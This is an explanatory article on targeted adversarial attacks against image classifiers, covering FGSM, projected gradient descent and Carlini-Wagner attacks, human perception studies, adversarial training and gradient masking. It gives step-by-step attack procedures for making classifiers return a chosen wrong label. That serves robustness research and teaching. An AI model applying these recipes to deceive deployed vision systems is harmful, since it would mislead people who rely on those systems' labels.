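# Targeted adversarial images on standard and robust classifiers

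## Images, classifiers and the targeted attack problem

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. They can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel a picture that someone has altered to cause an error. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance, then searches for a change to the picture that makes the classifier return that label.

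Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a dog as "cat". The attacker adjusts the pixels a little at a time in the direction that raises the classifier's score for "cat". On a standard model, trained only to be accurate on ordinary images, the label soon changes to "cat" while the picture still shows the same dog, with at most some faint grain. On a robust model, trained to keep its answer under any small change within a set limit, small adjustments usually fail. Larger adjustments made against a robust model can make the picture start to look like a cat.

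*Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) uses this pair of animals to describe a result from *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2019). Santurkar et al. pushed images toward many chosen classes on a robust classifier, and the resulting pictures resembled real members of those classes. They used randomly selected test images throughout, so the effect does not come from picking favorable examples.

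### Pictures as lists of numbers

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total. Image files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1, so the smallest step in brightness is 1/255, or about 0.004. The whole list, x, is a vector, or a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions called pixel space. An attack moves that point.

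Three datasets are common in this field. MNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifiers often use them at 224 × 224.

### Scores, loss and two different gradients

The network turns x into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x), and they can be any size. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

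F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

Suppose there are three classes, with logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck. Softmax gives about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the largest value, which here is dog.

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log F(x)ᵧ, which measures how wrong the output is when the label is y. In the example, the loss is 0.14 for "dog" and 2.14 for "cat". An attacker who wants the classifier to output "cat" has to lower the loss for "cat".

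An attack holds the classifier's weights fixed and uses the input gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, to find the direction in which to change the image. This gradient has one entry for each of the 150,528 numbers in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that number rises. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), compares it with the gradient used in training, which is taken with respect to the weights because training changes them to reduce the loss while the images stay fixed.

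For a small change δ the loss is roughly

L(x + δ, t) ≈ L(x, t) + ∇ₓL(x, t) · δ

where t is the target class. The last term is a sum of 150,528 products. If every entry of δ has the opposite sign to the matching entry of the gradient, all of those products lower the loss together, and changes of 1/255 apiece can add up to a large effect. Random noise has signs unrelated to the gradient, so its products mostly cancel. This fits the observation in the same notes that random noise seldom fools a classifier that a calculated change of similar size defeats.

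### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker with no limits could paste a photograph of a cat over the dog. To rule this out, researchers set a budget, ε, and require the size of δ to stay within it. They mostly measure size with one of two norms:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance in pixel space. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows each number to change by up to four brightness steps.

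If no number in an image changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most √n × ε, where n is how many numbers the image contains. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √n is about 388, so an ε of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. The attack reaches that figure only if it changes every number by the full amount. An ℓ2 limit restricts individual numbers much less tightly. With a limit of 6.1, an attacker could switch about 37 numbers from 0 to 1, which turns a dozen pixels from black to white. An ℓ2 limit also means little unless the image size is given. On CIFAR-10, √n is only about 55, and the same 4/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of 0.87.

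The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers on the same pictures at several resolutions and recorded the mean squared error, ‖δ‖₂²/n. For a robust model trained on photographs of food, the error needed for the attack to succeed on 90% of the correctly classified pictures fell from 0.000316 at 64 × 64 to 0.0000568 at 400 × 400. They conclude that larger images are easier to attack, which is right if the change is averaged over the n numbers in the image. But multiplying the error by n and taking the square root gives the ℓ2 distance, which rises from about 2.0 to 5.2.

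### The attack as an optimisation problem

With a loss and a norm in hand, the targeted attack on an image x with true label y is a constrained search. Choose a target t other than y, then

minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every number in x + δ staying between 0 and 1.

The attack succeeds if C(x + δ) = t. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so it drops t and maximises L(x + δ, y) under the same limits. The standard method for both is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and brings δ back within the budget after each one. Some attacks instead look for the smallest δ that achieves C(x + δ) = t, which gives a distance for each image rather than a success rate at a fixed budget.

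Any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class can never be smaller than the smallest change that produces any wrong class. How much larger it must be depends on the class chosen. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore reports results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks may be modest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks needed larger changes in their tests, but that the gap in mean squared error narrowed as image size increased.

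The formulas also assume a white-box setting, where the attacker has full access to the network and its weights and can therefore compute ∇ₓL. In a black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone proposing a defence to state the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and recommend assuming full knowledge. Their reason comes from cryptography, where a system does not count as safe if its safety depends on keeping the design secret. White-box access also suits purely scientific work, since it gives the most direct view of what a classifier responds to.

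### Why a norm is only a proxy for visibility

The budget is meant to keep the change from mattering to a person. Neither norm measures that directly, and experiments with people show that the norms are only loosely related to it.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, had participants use arrow keys to adjust the strength of a change to a photograph until they could just notice it. They analysed the 42 participants who passed every attention check. On a picture of a cat, one change altered the red value of 288 scattered pixels and another did the same to 288 pixels around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size under every ℓp norm. People noticed the scattered change at a median strength of 62 brightness steps and the one around the eyes at 37, so no ℓp norm can match what people notice.

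Their data also suggest that adversarial noise is not especially hard to see. On a picture of a macaw, participants noticed a PGD pattern at an ℓ2 norm equivalent to about 2 brightness steps per number, compared with about 8.5 for a change that moved every number equally toward mid-grey. The test was strict because participants could switch back to the original at any time.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran a looser test. They showed 330 people bird photographs at 224 × 224, one at a time, and asked whether each had been tampered with. People mostly missed changes of 1/255, caught a majority at 4/255, and caught over 80% at 8/255, the budget robustness papers use most often. Each person saw five versions of every photograph in the set, which probably made the changes easier to spot. In the user study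 in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), participants judging altered photographs of faces were at chance at 4/255 and right only 60.8% of the time at 8/255. Changes of 1/255 can fairly be called "imperceptible", but it is doubtful that changes of 8/255 can.

Norms fail in a more basic way when the changes are larger. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same norm, spread over a 224 × 224 image, would change each colour value by about 12 brightness steps and leave a grainy goldfinch. They also prove that finding a distance without this flaw is as hard as solving the whole recognition problem. If a distance always placed pictures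 of the same class nearer to each other than to pictures of any other class, labelling each new picture by its nearest labelled neighbour would classify perfectly.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

If a change within the budget can alter what the picture shows, it is unclear what counts as fooling the classifier. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) separates three definitions that other papers had often treated as one. Here x′ is the altered image, C is the classifier's answer and c is the true label.

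- Changed prediction: C(x′) ≠ C(x). The answer differs from the answer on the original.
- Corrupted instance: C(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region: C(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered image itself.

Starting from a photograph of a dog, they come apart as follows.

| What x′ shows | Classifier's answer, before → after | Changed prediction | Corrupted instance | Error region |
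|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | dog → cat | yes | yes | yes |
| a cat | dog → cat | yes | yes | no |
| a cat | dog → dog | no | no | yes |
| a dog | cat → cat | no | yes | yes |

All three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original image correctly and the change is too small to affect the true label, which covers most attacks on standard models. They differ greatly for a perfect classifier. Under the error-region definition, no attack on it can succeed, but under the other two it can look fragile simply because some pictures of dogs are close to pictures of cats.

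Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for that reason. It is hard to apply in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, true labels for the altered images are usually unavailable. Robust accuracy, the standard score for a defence, is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. It is a corrupted-instance measure because it takes the original image's label as correct.

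The failure in the third row of the table does occur, and robust accuracy does not measure it. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST classifier that was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then redrew digits by hand within that limit, and in 88% of cases people read a different digit. The classifier kept returning the old label, as guaranteed, so it agreed with people on only 12% of the redrawn digits. The limit of 0.4 is about thirteen times 8/255, and they chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which models withstood changes that large, so these numbers do not carry over to photographs.

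The second row applies to the dog and cat example. When an attacker with a large perturbation budget changes an image of a dog until a robust model labels it "cat", this counts as a failure in robust accuracy. But the label is only a mistake if people looking at the changed image would disagree with it, for example by calling it a dog with odd whiskers. If they would also call it a cat, then "cat" is the right answer.

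## Attacking a standard classifier by following its gradient

Since 2013, researchers have developed several ways to compute the change to an image of a dog that makes a standard model label it "cat". All of them follow the input gradient, and they differ mainly in the loss they lower, the number of steps they take and how they keep the change small.

### The penalised search

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes a network return a chosen label. A label is hard to search on directly, because it stays "dog" under nearly every tiny change and then jumps. They replaced the requirement with the cross-entropy loss for the target class, which varies smoothly, and minimised

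c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every number in x + δ between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how heavily a change to the image is penalised. If c is too high, the best solution is to leave the image alone, and the label stays "dog". If c is too low, the label becomes "cat" but the change is larger than necessary. The attack therefore solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c to find a small change that still produced the target label. Each run used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates how the loss curves from the gradients at recent steps. This would find the true minimum if the loss were bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss is not, so the answer is only an approximation.

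The attack succeeded on every image and every network tested. In one demonstration, it made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". Over 64 photographs, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 per pixel value, or about 1.7 brightness steps. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 per pixel value reduced small networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

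### One step, and the linear explanation

The penalised search needs many gradient computations for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut this to one. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) was untargeted, but the targeted form differs only in the class and the sign:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

Each number in the image moves by ε, down where the gradient is positive and up where it is negative. If the loss were exactly linear in x, no other change within the same ℓ∞ bound could lower it further, because each number would affect the loss independently and lower it most by moving the full ε.

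Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come from the nearly linear behavior of deep networks, whereas others had suspected extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, but small changes to the many inputs of a linear function can add up to a large change in its output.

A worked example shows the size of the effect. Let a score s = w · x + b measure the model's preference for "cat" over "dog", so that "cat" wins when s is positive. The image has 150,528 numbers, and every weight in w has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, and all the products add up:

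w · δ = 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4

Now keep the size of each change but choose its sign at random. The sum then averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006

The aligned change typically moves s √150,528, or about 388, times as far as the random change does. With logits of 4 for dog and 2 for cat, s starts at −2. The aligned change raises it to about +0.4 and the label becomes "cat", while the random change typically leaves it within about 0.01 of −2. Random noise would have to be 388 times larger to match the aligned change, which means moving each number by about 6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

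In general, the aligned change moves the score by εmn, where n is how many numbers the image contains and m is the average absolute value of a weight. A classifier for larger images may have smaller weights, so larger images are not necessarily easier to attack. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for common architectures at initialisation, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grows as √n.

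Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9% with a single step of ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. A maxout network, which has hidden layers, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Their best-known picture shows a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels a gibbon after each number in the image changes by about one brightness level.

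These attacks were all untargeted. Carlini and Wagner later tried the targeted form on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, with a random target class for each image. They searched for any step length ε that would work, and found one for only 2% of images.

### A loss on the logits

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalised search and changed the loss. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

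The inner difference is the strongest rival class's logit minus the target's. With κ = 0, f reaches zero as soon as the logit for "cat" equals the strongest rival's, and from then on only the size of the change adds to the objective. A larger κ makes the attack continue until "cat" leads by κ. Here c multiplies the loss, not the size of the change, so the smallest c that succeeds is usually best, and a binary search finds it.

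They also removed the need to check that pixels stay valid by searching over a new variable w, unrelated to the weights above, and setting x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every number in the image lies between 0 and 1, so the attack can use any optimiser.

They chose their loss by comparing seven candidates on MNIST. With random targets, the rival-minus-target margin succeeded on 44% of images when they computed it from the softmax probabilities and on 100% when they computed it from the logits. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but needed changes about 25% larger than the logit margin did.

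The reason lies in the softmax. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a class y:

∇ₓL(x, y) = −(1 − F(x)ᵧ) ∇ₓZ(x)ᵧ + Σᵢ≠ᵧ F(x)ᵢ ∇ₓZ(x)ᵢ

An untargeted attack tries to raise this loss for the true class. If the model gives "dog" a probability very close to 1, then 1 − F(x)ᵧ and all the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is the whole gradient. Multiplying the logits 4, 2 and 0 by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answer, but it lowers the probability of "cat" to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, as does its sign, and the attack never changes the image. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model appears robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. Croce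 and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient entries were nearly all zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made the attack work much better without changing any of the model's answers.

A targeted attack is less prone to vanishing gradients. It lowers the loss for "cat", and when the model is sure of "dog", setting y = t in the formula gives the "cat" logit a coefficient near −1 and the "dog" logit one near +1. The gradient is then at full strength and nearly the same as the gradient of the logit margin. It can still vanish if the software computes the softmax first, rounds the target's probability to zero and only then takes the logarithm. It also shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1, whereas the margin's gradient does not depend on the model's confidence.

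Carlini and Wagner explain the weaker results of cross-entropy differently. They report that its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ at the adversarial one, so a c large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. The formula gives that pattern for a loss based on the target's probability, but not for one based on the logarithm of that probability. Their explanation therefore probably fits the other losses they tested better than it fits cross-entropy.

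### Projected gradient descent

The Carlini–Wagner attack finds very small changes, but it is slow. In the comparison of losses, each image took 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps per round. Many experiments only test whether an attack can succeed within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and repeating the sign step is enough for that.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced this version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They changed each pixel value by one brightness step at a time, recomputed the gradient at the new image, and clipped the total change to the budget. They targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, which produces more significant mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues identified the procedure as projected gradient descent in *Towards Deep Learning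 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and started it from random points inside the budget. The targeted form, for an image x, a target t, a budget ε and a step size α, is as follows.

1. **Start.** Set x₀ = x, or add to each number a random amount between −ε and ε and clip the result to the range 0 to 1.
2. **Gradient.** Compute g = ∇ₓL(xₖ, t), the input gradient of the loss for the target class at the current image.
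3. **Step.** Move against it. For an ℓ∞ budget, set x′ = xₖ − α · sign(g). For an ℓ2 budget, set x′ = xₖ − α · g/‖g‖₂.
4. **Projection.** Let δ = x′ − x. For ℓ∞, clip every entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε. For ℓ2, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its norm exceeds ε.
5. **Clipping.** Set any number in x + δ that is below 0 to 0, and any above 1 to 1. This only moves numbers back toward the original, so the change stays within the budget. The result is xₖ₊₁.
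6. **Stopping.** Stop if the classifier returns t. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps. An attacker who wants a confident answer uses all the steps and keeps the image with the lowest loss.

To save the result as an ordinary image file, the attacker must also round each pixel value to a whole brightness level and check that the classifier still gives the target label.

With sign steps, the step size and the number of steps determine how far the image can move. Steps that are too large jump back and forth across a good solution, and very small ones may not reach it. For a budget of 16 brightness levels, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of one level each, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget but leaves little room to change direction. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of ε/4, for a total of 5ε. Each pixel value can vary over a range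 of 2ε, so this is enough to cross the whole range and come back.

Croce and Hein's attack adjusts its own step size. It starts at 2ε and halves the step when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have improved the attack's objective, or when the best value has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. On 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, it reduced average robust accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the best fixed-step setting. Keeping the fixed steps but replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin reduced it to 50.4%, so in these untargeted tests changing the loss helped more than adapting the step size.

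Random restarts guard against a bad starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran the untargeted attack from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs found changes to each image that were nearly at right angles to one another but produced very similar losses. An image therefore has many different adversarial versions of about equal strength, and a few restarts usually find one. A much stronger version could still exist where gradient steps rarely reach.

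### How the attacks compared

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with the earlier ones on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives the average ℓ∞ change over successful attacks, in brightness steps, with the success rate in brackets. "Repeated sign steps" refers to the method of Kurakin and colleagues, without random starts.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, random target | ImageNet, random target | ImageNet, least likely class |
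|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 7.4 (51%) | 16 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Repeated sign steps | 3.6 (100%) | 2.6 (99%) | 7.7 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3.3 (100%) | 1.5 (100%) | 2.6 (100%) |

Most of the improvement on ImageNet comes from repeating the step. The better loss and a direct search for the smallest change reduce the size further, especially for the hardest target. Carlini and Wagner say they could give an ImageNet picture any label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of at most one brightness step. The averages in their table suggest that this holds for easy targets but not for every class.

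Their ℓ2 attack on ImageNet, with random targets, needed perturbations with an average norm of 0.96. For a 299 × 299 image, that is equivalent to changing about 22% of the color values by one brightness step.

### How far the linear account holds

If a network were linear around an image, its gradient would be the same everywhere nearby, so repeated steps would all point in the same direction and gain nothing over one long step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises this objection, which has a good deal of support. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports the accuracy of a standard Inception v3 under attacks aimed at the least likely class, with the budget measured in brightness steps.

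| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

With a budget of two brightness levels, the single-step and repeated-step attacks perform fairly similarly. Beyond that, a longer single step barely reduces accuracy further, while repeated steps continue to lower it. Mądry and colleagues also found that with small budgets the loss is often linear enough for one step to work nearly as well as PGD. With larger budgets, they found successful changes that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation would have predicted that these changes lower the loss.

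Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, are exactly linear within each of many small regions. They computed every region boundary on the straight line from an image to its one-step adversarial version. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. They conclude that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

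That conclusion seems too strong. The explanation requires only that the sum ∇ₓL · δ be roughly right, and the gradient can change a great deal in ways that cancel out of this sum. Carlini and Wagner made a more relevant measurement. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the target's logit rose almost in a straight line between the original image and the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. But this test is lenient, since even y = x² between 0 and 1, which starts out flat, has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line.

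*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise measurements. It covers seven modern image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for a classifier to use. For each encoder, it reports the smallest change to the image at which the features' movement differed from the linear forecast by more than 10% in size or direction. For random directions, the median was between 0.05 and 0.31 brightness steps, depending on the encoder. For most of the encoders, that is less than the rounding error of an ordinary image file. In the direction of greatest sensitivity, the forecast failed at even smaller changes, and the features moved less than it predicted.

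A budget of 4/255 is therefore far outside the range where the linear forecast is accurate, and the 2.4 in the worked example would probably be an overestimate for a real network. But even if the attack moved the score only a tenth as far as predicted, that would still be about 39 times as far as random noise of the same size would move it.

One step is provably enough for networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) considers a network whose output is at most a in size and whose gradient has norm at least C. It shows that, with high probability, the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient over that distance lowers the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so a positive output turns negative. A slightly longer argument proves the same for a single step. Trained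 networks need not behave this way, and the measurements above suggest that they often do not.

The linear account explains well why tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but not how to reach one chosen class among a thousand. That usually requires taking many steps and recomputing the gradient at each one.

### What the changes look like

Most of these changes are too faint to see, so researchers magnify them. A sign step moves each colour value up or down by the same amount, so each pixel in the magnified picture of the change has one of only eight colours, and the picture looks like coloured static. Szegedy and colleagues magnified the changes that made a classifier label images as ostriches. Magnified tenfold and centred on mid-grey, these changes look like mottled texture with no ostrich shapes.

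The same attack works even on a very simple model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. For a linear model, the sign step is exactly the most damaging change, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate to 99%. They printed the pattern of changes and remarked that a person would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s.

Carlini and Wagner started from an all-black image and looked for the smallest change that would make a standard MNIST model classify it as each digit. An earlier attack, which altered a few pixels by large amounts, had produced recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5. Their stronger attack produced no recognisable digits, so the visible strokes in the earlier images were apparently not needed for the classification.

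## Training a classifier to resist the attack

At each step of adversarial training, the program attacks a batch of training images, adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with a single sign step as the attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues replaced that step with PGD, and most robust models today are trained with some version of their method.

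### A minimum over weights of a maximum over changes

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over training images x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that any allowed change can cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack on a network with fixed weights, and the outer minimum trains the network against it. If the worst-case loss on an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, the true class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can change the predicted label. This guarantee requires the true maximum, and PGD finds a high loss that may not be the highest. A low loss under PGD therefore suggests robustness but doesn't prove it.

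A linear model shows how the inner maximum affects the weights. Let the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let the score be s = w · x + b, so that y·s is positive when the answer is right. The worst change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers y·s by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Suppose number i in the image is on average mᵢ higher in one class than in the other. The weight wᵢ can add |wᵢ|mᵢ/2 to the average of y·s, but the attack subtracts ε|wᵢ|, so the weight helps only if mᵢ is more than 2ε. At a budget of 8/255, the class averages must differ by more than 16 brightness steps. A standard linear model can classify well by adding up thousands of fainter differences, but under attack, each weight it puts on one of them lowers the average of y·s.

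### One training step

A deep network has no such formula for the maximum, so every training step has to include an attack. Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness steps for CIFAR-10. One training step went as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their true labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Take seven PGD steps of two brightness levels each, in the direction that raises the loss for the true label, and return to the budget after each one.
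4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still using the original labels.
5. Take the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and update them.

The program then discards the attacked images. When the same photograph comes up again, the attack starts afresh against the new weights.

Step 5 treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst change δ* depends on the weights. By the chain rule, the full gradient has an extra term for how δ* shifts with the weights. At a maximum, those shifts don't change the loss to first order, so the extra term vanishes. Danskin's theorem makes this precise for smooth functions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions fail here, because networks with ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. As evidence that the method still works, they report that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

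Each step computes seven gradients for the attack and one for the update, so it takes about eight times as much computation as a step of ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, give a range of 3 to 30 times for adversarial training in general. Some versions also train on unaltered images. Durgule, for example, weighted the losses on attacked and original images equally.

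### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and measured the accuracy of each version on test images. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Training images | No attack | One sign step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with one sign step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

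The network in the middle row is more accurate on images altered by the single-step attack than on unaltered ones, but it has no resistance to PGD. A true worst-case attack could never raise accuracy, because leaving the image alone is one of the allowed changes. The single step depends on the true label, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the pattern of the change.

One-step training can work better at smaller budgets, because a single step is then often nearly as strong an attack as PGD. Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet model at 4/255 and compared one attack step with three in the final phase of training. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.6% with one step and 52.5% with three.

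Adversarial training worked better on larger networks. On MNIST, the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although they were accurate after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 45.8%. It also reduced the loss on attacked training images from 1.11 to 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the true class. The wide network therefore fit its attacked training images almost perfectly but still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images.

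This suggests that the network was limited more by the amount of training data than by its capacity, and later results support that. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, lists two CIFAR-10 models trained with the same method. The larger one used only the standard training set and has a robust accuracy of 57.09%. The smaller one was trained with 20 million additional synthetic images and reaches 67.73%.

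On MNIST the budget was 0.3, or about 76 brightness steps. The robust network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. A single sign step reduced a standard network's accuracy to 6.4%. Part of the robust network's success is specific to MNIST. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer had learned to threshold the pixels. Most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white, so a cut-off in the middle removes a change of 0.3 entirely. Accuracy dropped sharply once the budget went slightly above 0.3. Photographs have no such gap between dark and light values, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy declined smoothly as the budget grew.

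### Standard and robust models at the same budget

WideResNet-28-10 is a residual network with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width. On RobustBench, a standard version trained on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best robust version, trained with 20 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 92.16% and a robust accuracy of 67.73%. A much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images leads the list, at 93.68% and 73.71%. A model from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper is near the bottom, at 87.14% and 44.04%.

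On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. At that budget, the accuracy of the standard Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues attacked in 2016 fell to 5.5%. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested four robust models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The weakest, a ResNet-101, had 71.0% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy. The strongest, a large Swin transformer, had 79.7% and 62.3%.

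Wang and colleagues reached the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0%, with a model of about a billion parameters trained on about a billion images from the web. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on 112 × 112 images with one attack step, then trained briefly on full-size images with three steps. They trained the model only against ℓ∞ changes, but it also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 percentage points under ℓ2 attacks.

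### Gradient masking

All of these figures depend on how well the attack works, and researchers have often mistaken gradient masking for robustness.

Mądry and colleagues first reported that the MNIST network described above also had "significant resistance" to ℓ2 attacks, with good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. A change of that size can alter which digit the picture shows, so an attack that fails at that budget is probably not working. In a later version of the paper, they attacked the network using only its output labels and found it much more fragile. They suspect that the network's learned thresholds had made PGD fail. A threshold's output is flat except at the cut-off, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

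In earlier work, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, but they tested only with a single gradient step. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

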